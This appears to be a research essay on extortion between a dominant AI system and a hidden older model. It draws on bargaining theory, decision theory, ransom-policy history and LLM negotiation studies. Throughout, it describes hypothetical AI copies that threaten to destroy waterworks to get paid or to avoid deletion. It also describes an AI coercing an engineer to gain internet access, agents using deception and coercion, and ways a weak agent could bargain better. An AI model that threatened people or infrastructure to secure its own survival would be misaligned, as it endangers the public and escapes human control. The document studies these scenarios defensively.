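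Suppose the other 999 copies are out of contact, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of attacking regardless of any deal. As with hiding, the risk depends on how alike the copies are. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.998^999, or about 86%, so meeting one copy's demands does little to prevent an attack. If they all make the same decision, the chance is only 0.2%.

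If copies of the old model stay in touch and one copy's demand succeeds, the others have the same reason to repeat it. Paying 10 to each of 1,000 copies would take 10,000 to prevent a loss of 1,000, and paying stops making sense once 100 of them ask. A successful kidnapper may inspire imitators too, but they need time, nerve and a victim, whereas a copy can repeat the demand as soon as it learns that the first one worked. Having many copies therefore makes the old model harder to destroy, but it also gives the dominant system less reason to pay.

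A copy might anticipate this. *Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses decision-makers that consider how closely their own choices are linked to others' choices. A copy that reasoned this way would treat its demand as 1,000 demands and expect a refusal. It could instead ask for a thousandth as much, or the copies could agree on one spokesman.

The dominant system can pay the old model to describe the flaw rather than to stay silent, an option it lacks with the kidnapper. Repairing the software would then remove the threat from all 1,000 copies at once. The old model would presumably charge more for the description, since it would have no protection afterwards.

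### Can the system punish an agent that has no body?

Baumann suggests that retaliation, for example through prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare in human society. A kidnapper can lose money, freedom or life, but the old model has no freedom to lose in that sense, and deleting one of its 1,000 copies leaves the other 999.

Deleting all of them might not end the threat either. In one of Baumann's more speculative examples, an AI tells an engineer, Bob, to connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if it takes over the world without his help. Bob can defend himself by making sure he can switch the AI off. But someone might later start another version of the same system, and the AI could argue that this successor would carry out the threat.

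The weaker agent gains from this difference, but it isn't immune to punishment. If it makes a demand, it wants something, and the dominant system may be able to make that thing harder to get. If the old model wants computing power, for example, the system can punish it by shutting down the servers it uses. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about today's agents, which may not suffer harm as people do but depend on tools, finishing their tasks and performance scores. Another agent can pressure them by interfering with any of these. An agent would be much harder to deter if the system couldn't affect its goal at all.

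### Who remembers whether an agent kept its word?

A criminal gang can build a reputation under a name. This is harder for anonymous copies of an AI, because the dominant system can't tell a copy that honoured an earlier bargain from one that broke it. A copy could prove its identity with a secret digital key, but the key is a file, so any other copy or thief that obtains it can sign messages with it too.

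Everyone who holds the key, or every copy of the model, therefore shares one reputation. A single copy that attacks after receiving payment can ruin the credibility of the other 999. Baumann observes that human extortionists, such as those in the mafia, sometimes earn respect by carrying out threats, but that respect is of little use to an agent that is hiding and can't meet its admirers.

The dominant system, by contrast, is a single party that everyone recognises, so others can remember how it responded to the last threat. Being recognisable helps it if it has always refused and hurts it if it has given in before.

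### Does a faster negotiation leave room for second thoughts?

Two AI systems could exchange a thousand offers before any person had read the first, whereas talks over a human hostage can last for weeks. Police use that time to search, and a mediator may calm both sides down.

Fast decisions can still be thoughtful, however. Payne notes that President Kennedy's advisers spent 43 recorded hours discussing the Cuban Missile Crisis, which came to about 260,000 words. The models in Payne's simulated crises wrote about three times as much. But speed removes the chance for an outsider to notice that a threat is based on a mistake. In Payne's simulation, random accidents occasionally replaced a player's chosen move with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident. A copy that accidentally damaged a pump might have only seconds to persuade the dominant system that it hadn't meant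 to.

Speed mostly favours the stronger side, which can do more thinking in an hour than an agent on one server can in a month. The weaker agent benefits from speed only if it sets a deadline so short that nobody could physically reach its hardware in time.

### Would a court make any difference?

A ransom agreement between humans is like a deal between AIs in that no court would enforce it. But human institutions affect ransom bargaining in other ways. Police pursue the kidnapper after the payment, banks trace the money, and a go-between whom both sides trust can hold it until the hostage is free.

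In a unipolar world, the dominant system would run or control all of these, so it would be better at hunting the old model than any police force. But nobody neutral would be left to hold the payment, so the system would lose some of its ability to make a deal, which would also hurt the old model.

### What if the agent wants something very cheap, or impossible?

The target of a kidnapping can usually work out what the kidnapper wants and how much it would cost. Training might have given an AI much stranger goals. For example, a copy might ask only that one small server keep running a pointless calculation. If the system loses 0.01 by agreeing, it loses 10 by satisfying all 1,000 copies. Both sides may then be better off with a deal, provided the copies don't ask for more afterward.

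Another agent might demand that the dominant system abandon its own goals, or that every copy of a competing model cease to exist, including copies nobody can find. No ransom could satisfy an agent with such values, and neither side gains from them. The dominant system can only try to find the agent first.

Many demands, such as those for computing power, would fall between these extremes because granting them changes the balance of power. A human ransom can have the same effect, as Baumann notes of payments to terrorists. But an AI agent could use computing power to run many more copies of itself the same day, much faster than a kidnapper could use ransom money to recruit others.

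### Splitting up and outbidding

The target can also take advantage of how easy software is to divide. Baumann considers a version where Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten don't help one another, Alice can threaten them separately at little risk, which may be how ransomware works. If they always retaliate together, she gains less from each victim but risks just as much.

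Alice could also threaten all ten at once. Each would be tempted to refuse and hope the others paid enough to satisfy her. Anyone who did pay might still lose the $1,000 because somebody else refused. Both considerations make paying less attractive, so the threat is less likely to work.

Unlike a person, a dominant AI system might be able to split into several agents. It could give each city its own subagent, with a small budget and no authority over the rest, so that a threat to one city's water could extract only that budget. Baumann is not confident that splitting would work and thinks that joining together might even be better. One problem is that subagents with identical values would all care about the city's water, so the old model might expect the other subagents to contribute regardless of the formal rules.

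Extortionists can also compete with one another, as in the threat auctions that Baumann doubts would work well. Human gangs sometimes avoid this by dividing up territory. Whether copies of one model compete depends on what they want. If 1,000 copies all want the dominant system to preserve their shared weights, one concession satisfies them all, so they have no reason to compete. But if each wants its own server and the system will pay for only ten, each has a reason to make its threat more frightening than the others'.

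### Why might two sides fight when a deal would be better?

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so in principle there is usually a deal that both would prefer. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war from international relations to ask why an AI and humanity might fail to reach one.

Two sides dispute resources worth 1. War would destroy a share d, and side A would win the remainder with probability p. A therefore expects p × (1 − d) from fighting, and B expects (1 − p) × (1 − d). If each has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20%, each expects 0.4, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4. But if each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56. No division can give both that much, because the total would be 1.12 and the resources are worth only 1.

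Goldstein calls this an *information failure* and thinks it is especially likely between AI and humanity. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to its odds in a war, and nobody has fought such a war before. Weapons that kill people may do nothing to software. Even an AI's developers can't easily predict what strategies it would use outside the situations it was trained in. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Some people might assume that an AI could only ever be an obedient tool, and so in effect put their own chance of victory at 100%. With so little reliable information, bluffing may have a larger effect than usual.

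Goldstein also describes two *commitment problems*, in which a good deal exists but the sides can't rely on each other to keep it. The first arises when one side expects its rival to become much stronger. It may prefer to attack now, since the rival could demand better terms later. The second concerns limits on fighting. Human enemies often stop at lines that both recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas, partly because each has similar things to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, so a promise to spare them would be worth nothing to it.

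Goldstein's analysis covers AIs with roughly human-level power. It leaves out dramatically stronger AIs on the grounds that they wouldn't bargain with humans, just as people who step on anthills don't bargain with the ants. The analysis therefore needs some changes before it applies to a dominant system and an old model.

Some of these problems are smaller when both sides are AIs. Neither is likely to assume that software can't bargain. They may have learned from much of the same text and may weigh evidence in similar ways. If the old model's weights are public, the dominant system can also study them. Both have stored weights and servers to lose, so they could perhaps agree on limits that matter to both, such as never erasing the other's last copy.

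Other problems grow when one side is far more capable. The old model has no experience with anything like its opponent, and its information may be years out of date. The system keeps improving while the old model doesn't, so the old model's threat loses value every month. In Goldstein's terms, the old model is the declining side, which gives it a reason to act early. Symmetrical limits also become harder to find. Goldstein suggests, for example, a published "price list" that might match each human city with a computing cluster the AI would lose if it attacked, but an agent on one rented server has no cluster to list.

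If an old AI model has no chance of winning, p is 0 in the bargaining model. The old model then expects nothing from a fight and the dominant system expects 1 − d, so the dominant system would concede up to d to avoid fighting. This extension is not Goldstein's, and it ignores interception and later threats. It implies that a hopelessly weak agent's bargaining power comes entirely from the damage it can do, which is why the ants, whose d is close to zero, get nothing.

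In this case, a deal is always possible in principle, even when the two sides disagree, because an agent that expects nothing from fighting should accept any payment. Disagreement can still lead to an attack if the agent overestimates d, asks for too much and has already committed itself to attacking if refused.

### How much does the weaker model lose in a negotiation?

Researchers have had stronger and weaker language models bargain with each other, mostly over prices. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Their baseline was a set of deals in which DeepSeek-R1 played both buyer and seller. Compared with that baseline, weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1 received 9.5% less on average, and GPT-3.5, the worst of them, received 14% less. Weaker buyers paid between 1% and 2% more.

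In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was only $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer. The employees didn't seem to notice the difference, and rated deals by the two models as equally fair.

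Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. As the buyer, GPT-5.2 captured 52% of the gains against the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini captured 35% when it bought from GPT-5.2. Patience mattered more than this difference between the models. In these pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% to 67%, depending on which side lost more from each round of delay.

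If that carried over to extortion, the dominant system would probably have both advantages, because it gains from stalling unless the old model can set a credible deadline.

General ability doesn't determine who bargains better, though. Liang and Xu found that Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the experiment, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to leading models from OpenAI and Google. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a model with 30 billion parameters, trained specifically to bargain, extracted more than twice as much as larger models such as GPT-5.4. A residual agent with similar training might bargain better than a more capable opponent without it, although a dominant system could presumably be trained this way too.

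Some of the failures were basic. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the least capable group of models agreed to contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable group never did. Zhu and colleagues found that the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases. Some buyers revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the list price. Others kept asking for discounts after the seller had stated a firm minimum price, until the time limit ended the talks.

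Models also made poor use of a strong position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced, and found that models conceded more when their position was strong than when it was weak. According to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents mostly understood what the other side valued but didn't consistently use that knowledge as leverage. A weak extortionist would benefit from such mistakes, but it would be reckless to expect them from a system that had already outcompeted every rival.

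### Why is haggling weak evidence about threats?

Unlike a buyer who rejects a bad price and keeps the money, a target that refuses an extortionist may lose what was threatened, such as a waterworks. Baumann points out that a successful threat also encourages others to make more threats, whereas a successful sale encourages them to offer more trade. A model that is good at finding a price both sides can accept may therefore be bad at deciding when to refuse altogether.

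Models reached agreement in 98.9% of the price negotiations in Liang and Xu's study. But in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, although models did sometimes reduce the level of violence. The two studies used different models, rules and goals, so the results don't show that threats alone caused the difference. They do show that we can't assume agreement will be as common in a crisis as in price negotiations.

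The scheduling experiment by Smith and colleagues is closer to extortion, because it compared coercion with other tactics in the same negotiation. Agents told to deceive got their preferred meeting time in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% of runs ended without a meeting. Coercion succeeded less often and ended without a meeting far more often, mostly against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such targets tended to offer a compromise, while the coercive agent tended to hold out for everything. A weak agent might therefore do better by lying about what it can destroy than by relying on pressure alone, at least against a target that can't check its claims. A dominant system could check much more than a scheduling assistant can.

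None of these experiments had a much weaker agent threaten a much stronger one with serious harm. The haggling results suggest that unequal models get unequal deals, but they don't show whether the stronger model would give in to a threat.

### Are these only differences of degree?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that AI extortion is a new kind of threat, since human conflicts offer precedents. Gangs replace members who go to prison. Governments bargain through deputies whom they can later disown, and some fanatics don't fear death. States have considered automated weapons, and Payne cites research suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. Groups without a leader make threats too. Goldstein compares loosely coordinated AIs to guerrillas and notes that most wars today are civil wars.

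The sceptic seems right about punishment, speed and institutions. Each has a fairly close human parallel, and what we know about that parallel should also apply to AI agents, though the numbers will differ. Copying is harder to compare to anything human. A gang has to recruit members who have interests of their own, so the police can offer one of them a lighter sentence for betraying the rest. Copying an AI agent takes only a file and a computer, and a similar offer may not work on the copy because it shares the other agents' goals.

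But the same similarity can help the dominant system. Police who understand one kidnapper still have to guess about the next, whereas a system that learns how one copy makes decisions has learned a great deal about the other 999. Experience in hostage negotiation might be a fair guide to dealing with a group of copies under one coordinator, but it would include nothing like 1,000 copies that had lost touch with each other, each able to carry out the same threat and none able to call off the others.

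## How should a dominant AI respond to threats?

The old model has sent its demand, and the dominant system is searching for the model's servers. If it finds them in time, it can destroy the model and ignore the demand. If it doesn't, it can refuse, or comply under rules that discourage further demands. Before any threat arrived, it could also have given itself a surrogate goal, so that threats would target something harmless, or offered hidden agents better terms than they would likely get through extortion.

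### Can a refusal policy survive the first threat?

An agent that is sure the dominant system will refuse gains nothing by threatening it. But if a threat arrives anyway, the system may lose less by paying. In the earlier example, it could pay 10 or refuse and lose 25 on average. A system that weighs only those two numbers will pay, and an agent that foresees this will make the threat.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent should refuse blackmail even after receiving the threat. They imagine a blackmailer who predicts how a woman called Fiona will respond and writes to her only if she seems likely to pay. They argue that once Fiona has the letter, she should ask what would have happened if her way of making decisions led to refusal. The blackmailer would have predicted that and sent no letter, so she should refuse. They give her the same advice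 if the blackmailer is an imperfect predictor.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) reaches the same answer by comparing policies instead of single actions. A blackmailer who predicts well threatens only agents whose policy is to pay, so anyone designing an agent that might face blackmail should make it refuse. An updateless agent, which sticks to the policy it would have chosen in advance, keeps refusing even when it can see that the threat is real.

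In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, calls the paper's advice on blackmail insane. Suppose a blackmailer wants one dollar to keep a secret that would ruin you, and will never come back. Schwarz argues that you should pay, because the blackmail has already happened and you can no longer avoid it. But he accepts that an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build should count the threats that the agent would never receive. Even then, the best design depends on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might set out to punish agents that refuse to pay.

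Like the engineer, a dominant system can choose its policy years before the first demand, and it expects more than one. The two sides would therefore give it much the same advice about ordinary threats. They still disagree about a single enormous threat that nobody could repeat, where refusing would not protect the system from any future threat.

Schwarz also mentions that a simpler way to build an agent that refuses threats is to make it so proud that it would rather suffer the harm than submit. That might suit a person with an embarrassing secret, but it is less attractive in a system that protects a city, because the residents would suffer the harm.

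Whether refusal is worthwhile depends on how well weaker agents predict the system's response. Suppose 100 hidden agents could each demand 10. If they all know that the system gives in, they all make the demand, and it loses 1,000. If the system refuses, only the agents that misjudge it make threats, and it loses an average of 25 per threat. It therefore loses less by refusing if fewer than 40 agents misjudge it. With the larger attack from the earlier example, where the system loses an average of 500 per refusal, refusing is better only if fewer than two agents misjudge it.

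### Who would threaten a system that never pays?

In *Blackmail, continued*, an online discussion, one participant imagines 1,000 agents that pay blackmailers and ten that always refuse. If blackmailers can't tell the two groups apart, they threaten everyone, and the ten suffer for a policy that nobody noticed. A dominant system is easier to recognise, but a hidden agent may still not know the system's policy. Some extortionists also make threats without trying to predict how each victim will respond. A ransomware gang, for example, can send the same program to thousands of companies and wait to see who pays.

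Other agents cause harm by mistake. A participant in another discussion, *I ignore all threats of blackmail*, asks what to do about an AI that wrongly expected its target to give in and has already started hurting people. If each side can misread the other, strict refusal may leave both stuck. The participant suggests that an agent might escape by following a more conventional decision theory once in 10,000 cases. A more ordinary remedy is to refuse the demand but keep talking. For example, if a broken cable has set off the old model's automatic device, the old model may want to stop it as much as the dominant system does.

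The same discussion distinguishes an AI that tortures people to gain leverage from one that does it for enjoyment. A dominant AI should refuse the first one's demands. If the second offers to stop in exchange for something else it wants, the deal would leave both sides better off than if they had never bargained, so it counts as trade under Baumann's definition.

If a dominant system pays only agents that actually want to cause harm, it gives people a reason to create such agents. Someone could train an old model to want waterworks destroyed, then collect money for holding it back. The dominant system would have to find out where the desire came from and refuse to pay if someone had instilled it for extortion. It may not be able to learn this from a message sent by a hidden server.

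### What have no-ransom policies achieved?

The United States has refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since March 1973, when gunmen in Khartoum seized two American diplomats. President Nixon said at a press conference that his government would not give in to blackmail, and within hours the gunmen had killed both men and a Belgian official. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) recounts how Nixon's answer became general policy without a review of the alternatives.

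The US policy of refusing to pay ransoms hasn't obviously protected Americans from capture. Jenkins cites a terrorism database that lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, more than any other nationality in the comparison. Britons, whose government also refuses to pay, come second with 149 cases. The French and German governments reportedly do pay, and the database lists 143 French and 108 German cases. These totals don't show whether refusing to pay deters kidnappers, because there may simply be more Americans in dangerous places.

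*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) uses a statistical model to estimate that kidnappers' success in winning concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimated increase was 26% to 57%.

Two other studies suggest the opposite. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear evidence that the policy of refusing ransom makes kidnappers target Americans less often, but strong evidence that it endangers hostages after they are captured. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, compared with one in three Britons and one in four Americans. Jenkins also reports a study in which such groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western hostages, though he thinks their hatred of the United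 States explains part of the gap.

Jenkins thinks the evidence that paying ransoms encourages kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, though he admits that his support for this is weak. His reading seems the fairest, since kidnappers may hear of a large ransom and copy the crime, yet take little notice of a government's announcement that it will never pay.

He gives three reasons why they might ignore such an announcement. They may not know about the policy, they may not believe it, or they may want something other than a concession, such as publicity. A dominant AI could do better on the first two by broadcasting its policy wherever an agent might be listening and by being more consistent than the Reagan administration, which secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages released. It could do little about agents that want something other than a concession.

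A dominant AI would also have to control what others concede on its behalf. When the Argentine government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. If a dominant system refused every demand but a frightened city council could still hand over computing power, weaker agents would threaten the council.

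According to Jenkins, catching kidnappers and destroying their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on ransom does. Families in the United States routinely pay ordinary criminals, but kidnapping has stayed limited there because kidnappers face a high risk of arrest and long sentences. Similarly, if a dominant system intercepts nearly every agent that threatens it, occasional payments may matter little. Its payment policy matters most when it can't find the agents, which is also where the evidence for refusing to pay is weakest.

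### Could it pay sometimes without inviting more threats?

When a city is about to lose its water and the demand is small, a dominant AI has a simple reason to give in. But it is hard to write a rule that saves the city without encouraging other agents to make the same demand.

A rule based on the size of the threat would work badly. If the dominant system gave in whenever it expected refusing to cause losses above a set amount, every agent would know how large an attack to prepare. Keeping the rule secret might help for a while, but secrets can get out. The United States secretly sold arms to Iran to help free hostages held in Lebanon, and the sales became public in 1986. Even before then, groups in Lebanon had kidnapped more people while releasing others, so they still had hostages to trade.

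The system could instead refuse only those concessions that would help the agent make further threats. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of rifles it would buy. Computing power would likewise strengthen the old model, whereas a promise to store its weights safely would not give it any new means of causing harm. This rule helps only if the agent wants something harmless.

The system could also pay at random, but too rarely for threats to be profitable. In the earlier calculation, an agent with little to lose needed a 9% chance of payment to break even, and one that risked losing 50 needed 84%. The system could therefore meet 80% of demands from the second kind of agent without making threats worthwhile, but only 8% from the first. It would also have to convince agents that it was really choosing at random.

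A dominant AI could also meet a demand and then hunt down whoever made it. Brazil did something similar after guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador in 1969. The government released 15 prisoners in exchange for him, and later 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador. It made mass arrests after each release, including about 8,000 around the time of the last kidnapping. Jenkins concludes that the guerrillas lost the war despite winning every negotiation. But they kept kidnapping ambassadors and freed more prisoners each time, which shows that the crackdowns didn't deter the next kidnapping. The police also relied on arbitrary arrests and torture, which a protective AI would presumably rule out. Conceding and then retaliating would also make the dominant AI's own promises less believable.

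Paying one extortionist is most likely to lead to more demands when others are watching. In the 1790s, pirates from Algiers captured American ships and crews, and Congress sent $1 million to free them. Pirates from Tripoli then demanded their own payment, and over the next 20 years pirates captured another 700 Americans, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. Paying a residual agent makes most sense when it is alone, or when the payment buys something that also protects against the others, such as a description of the flaw they all plan to use.

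### How would a surrogate goal work?

Both refusing and paying leave the waterworks at risk. A surrogate goal is meant to protect it even when bargaining fails. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who fears that Bob will threaten to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses and he follows through, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

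For the dominant system, the procedure would go like this:

1. The system picks something harmless that costs a weaker agent as much as the real attack would. For example, the agent might waste a fixed amount of its own computing time on a pointless calculation.
2. It changes itself so that it responds to a threat of this waste exactly as it would respond to a threat against the waterworks.
3. It proves the change to potential threateners.
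4. An agent that wants payment threatens to waste the computing time, which is just as likely to work.
5. If the system refuses and the agent follows through, the agent loses the computing time and the city keeps its water.

The table below applies this to the earlier numbers, with a demand of 10, a harm of 1,000 and a loss of 2 to the agent. It shows the losses that matter to the people the system protects, not how strongly the system itself now objects to the pointless calculation.

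| | The agent threatens the waterworks | The agent threatens to waste computing time |
|---|---|---|
| **The system pays** | Agent +10, system −10 | Agent +10, system −10 |
| **The system refuses and the agent follows through** | Agent −2, system −1,000 | Agent −2, system 0 |

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. This one is a *safe Pareto improvement* because each outcome in the right-hand column is at least as good for both sides as the one beside it. We can tell this without knowing how often the system will pay or the agent will attack. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a history by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named them in 2017. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer then developed the more general theory of safe Pareto improvements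 for people who delegate their decisions to representatives.

Unlike a refusal policy, a surrogate goal doesn't reduce the threatener's profit. Baumann regards this as a major advantage, because threateners who lose profit may punish the target by harming something it really cares about. The drawback is that extortion stays as profitable as before, and the system in the table still loses 10 whenever it pays.

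The surrogate is hard to design. It has to be rare enough not to distract the system in everyday life, and it mustn't overlap with the real goal, or one attack could hit both. It also helps if the surrogate can vary in size, so that an agent that wants to raise the stakes can threaten a bigger sphere or a longer calculation instead of adding the waterworks to its threat.

Yudkowsky, who proposed a similar idea independently, thinks it fails because the new goal isn't stable. Once Alice cares about platinum spheres, she has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them. Baumann replies that Alice could also care about keeping her new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of taking such threats seriously.

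### Testing surrogate goals on language models

The first experiments on this idea appeared in April 2026. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company's ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and its surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of its own money.

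They compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model further on examples, so that it gave in to surrogate threats as often as to ordinary ones.
- **A three-step procedure** used separate conversations. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.
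- **The three-step procedure with a trained translator** was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

The researchers sampled 20 answers to each scenario and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure was nearly as good, and the simple prompt did much worse. The order was the same for every model. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. The results are incomplete because GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, which left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

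The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, such as in a bush fire. A model with a badly designed surrogate goal might take absurd measures to save the money. Under the three-step procedure, the chance that a model acted to save the money changed by roughly 1% to 5%, depending on the model. It changed by a little over 5% with the simple prompt and by about 9% with fine-tuning. When models used the simple prompt without reasoning first, the change exceeded 10%, which the researchers think would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

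The researchers also checked whether models would start giving in to nonsensical threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Fine-tuned models and the three-step procedure did well on this test, while the simple prompt gave inconsistent results. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, Claude 3 Opus did much worse with the simple prompt, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4 did not. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores.

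These results are more dated than the publication date suggests, because the models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024. Newer models might follow the simple prompt better, or have more trouble ignoring what they know about a threat. The researchers also had to adjust the basic prompts before testing, because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

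A larger limitation is that the models gave in or refused in response to written scenarios, with no actual threatener taking part. The experiment therefore supports step 2 of the procedure above, that developers can make a system treat two threats alike, but it didn't test whether a threatener would believe the system or switch to the harmless threat.

### Would a hidden agent switch targets?

A surrogate goal protects the waterworks only if the old model believes the dominant system really has that goal. Baumann hopes that advanced AIs could verify each other's goals by running faithful simulations. Two equally capable AIs might manage that, but an old model on a rented server can't simulate a dominant system. It has to take the system's word, and it has good reason to suspect a trick, because a system that only pretended to care about pointless calculations could ignore every threat aimed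 at them.

Even a sincere system might hesitate to give in to a surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model would be less inclined to give in if it knew the threat was a surrogate, because nobody would really be hurt, so their three-step procedure hides the original threat from the model that answers it. The people who control a dominant system would also know that the threat was a surrogate, and they might well overrule a payment that prevents only a waste of electricity. An agent that expects them to do so will go back to threatening the waterworks.

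If agents don't believe in the surrogate, that at least does little damage, because the system still cares about the waterworks as much as before and so faces the same threats as a system with no surrogate. This wouldn't hold if, to push agents towards the surrogate, the system also gave in less often to real threats. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that option but warn that it would change how the system treats a threatener too incompetent to notice the surrogate.

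Another obstacle is that some agents may find the real target easier to attack than the surrogate. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener that knows better than its target how much effort each threat would take to carry out. Suppose wasting the computing time takes every agent 2 units of effort, but one agent has already planted its software in the waterworks and could attack with 0.5. That agent will prefer to threaten the waterworks. The dominant system could redirect the threat by making the surrogate easier to threaten, but that would make extortion more attractive to every other agent.

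Some agents wouldn't switch their threats to the surrogate, whatever the incentive. One that wants the waterworks destroyed would gain nothing from threatening a harmless substitute. Another may have built its automatic device before it heard of the surrogate, and may be unable to change the target. Surrogate goals therefore work best on a calculating agent that wants payment, has not yet chosen its weapon and can check what the system cares about. A residual agent is least likely to meet the last condition, unless the dominant system's developers built in the surrogate from the start and published convincing evidence of it while outsiders could still check.

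### What if the system made an offer first?

All three responses treat the hidden agent as a threatener. But many agents may only want to keep existing, and may turn to threats because they expect to be deleted. The dominant system could make a standing offer to safely store the weights of any agent that comes forward without a threat, or to give it some computing time or a legal status that protects it.

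Salib and Goldstein make the best-known argument for using trade to prevent conflict between humans and AIs in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. In their model, humanity and an AI each choose whether to attack the other. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack, even though both would be better off if neither did. They propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides can gain from trade and have more to lose from a war.

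One reply, from an online forum, is that moderate trade may not be enough to prevent war. If peace is worth 3,500 to the AI but attacking a peaceful humanity is worth 4,000, the AI still attacks. If the two sides depend heavily on each other, peace is instead worth 4,000 and a surprise attack 3,000. Peace can then last, but so can war, because each side still does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Rights would therefore have to come with enough trade and trust to keep the peace.

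The argument changes again when one side is dominant, because Salib and Goldstein assume an AI strong enough to defeat humanity by striking first. A residual agent can't defeat a dominant system, so it has no victory to give up in exchange for rights. It also has little to trade, since a dominant system can do almost any work better than a model several generations old. Its only valuable offer is to stop hiding. A standing offer to such agents would therefore be closer to an amnesty than to a trade agreement.

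An amnesty could deter some threats that punishment can't. Suppose an agent is certain that the system will otherwise delete it, and it demands 100. If a refusal leaves it worse off by 1 on average, the threat is worth making when the chance of payment exceeds about 1%. Now suppose the system offers it safe storage, which it values at 30, but will withdraw the offer permanently if it makes a threat. The chance of payment must then exceed about 31%. If the agent only half trusts the offer and so values it at 15, the figure is about 16%. These numbers are made up, but they show that an offer can deter an agent with nothing else to lose, because making a threat would forfeit the offer.

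### Is an amnesty just a ransom paid in advance?

A sceptic could say that the dominant system offers hidden agents an amnesty only because they are dangerous, so it is giving in to all of them at once. This is partly true, since nobody would offer an amnesty to a forgotten customer-service bot that could do no harm and had no goals.

A ransom gives agents a reason to become more dangerous because it rewards the most frightening threat. An amnesty is meant to reward surrender, but it creates the same incentive unless its terms are the same for every agent, however much harm that agent could do. If better-armed agents get better terms, every agent has a reason to arm itself before coming forward. The system must therefore fix its terms in advance, refuse to negotiate them, and withdraw the offer from any agent that makes a threat.

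If every agent that surrendered received computing time, the old model could make 1,000 copies of itself and hand in 999 to collect more. The system could avoid this by making one offer to each model instead of each copy. Safe storage suits that rule because unaltered copies have the same weights, so one pocket-sized drive can preserve them all. People might also release new agents to claim the reward, so the offer should cover only agents that were already running when the system announced it.

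An amnesty won't sway agents that don't value what it offers. An agent with a goal in the outside world may see no point in being stored on a drive forever. Others won't trust the offer, and legal rights don't solve this, because a dominant system would also control the courts.

### Which response suits which threatener?

| The threatener | The most suitable response | The main risk |
|---|---|---|
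| **Understands the system's policy and wants a payment** | Refuse | It doubts that the system will really refuse |
| **Mainly wants to go on existing** | A standing offer, made before any threat | It doesn't trust the offer |
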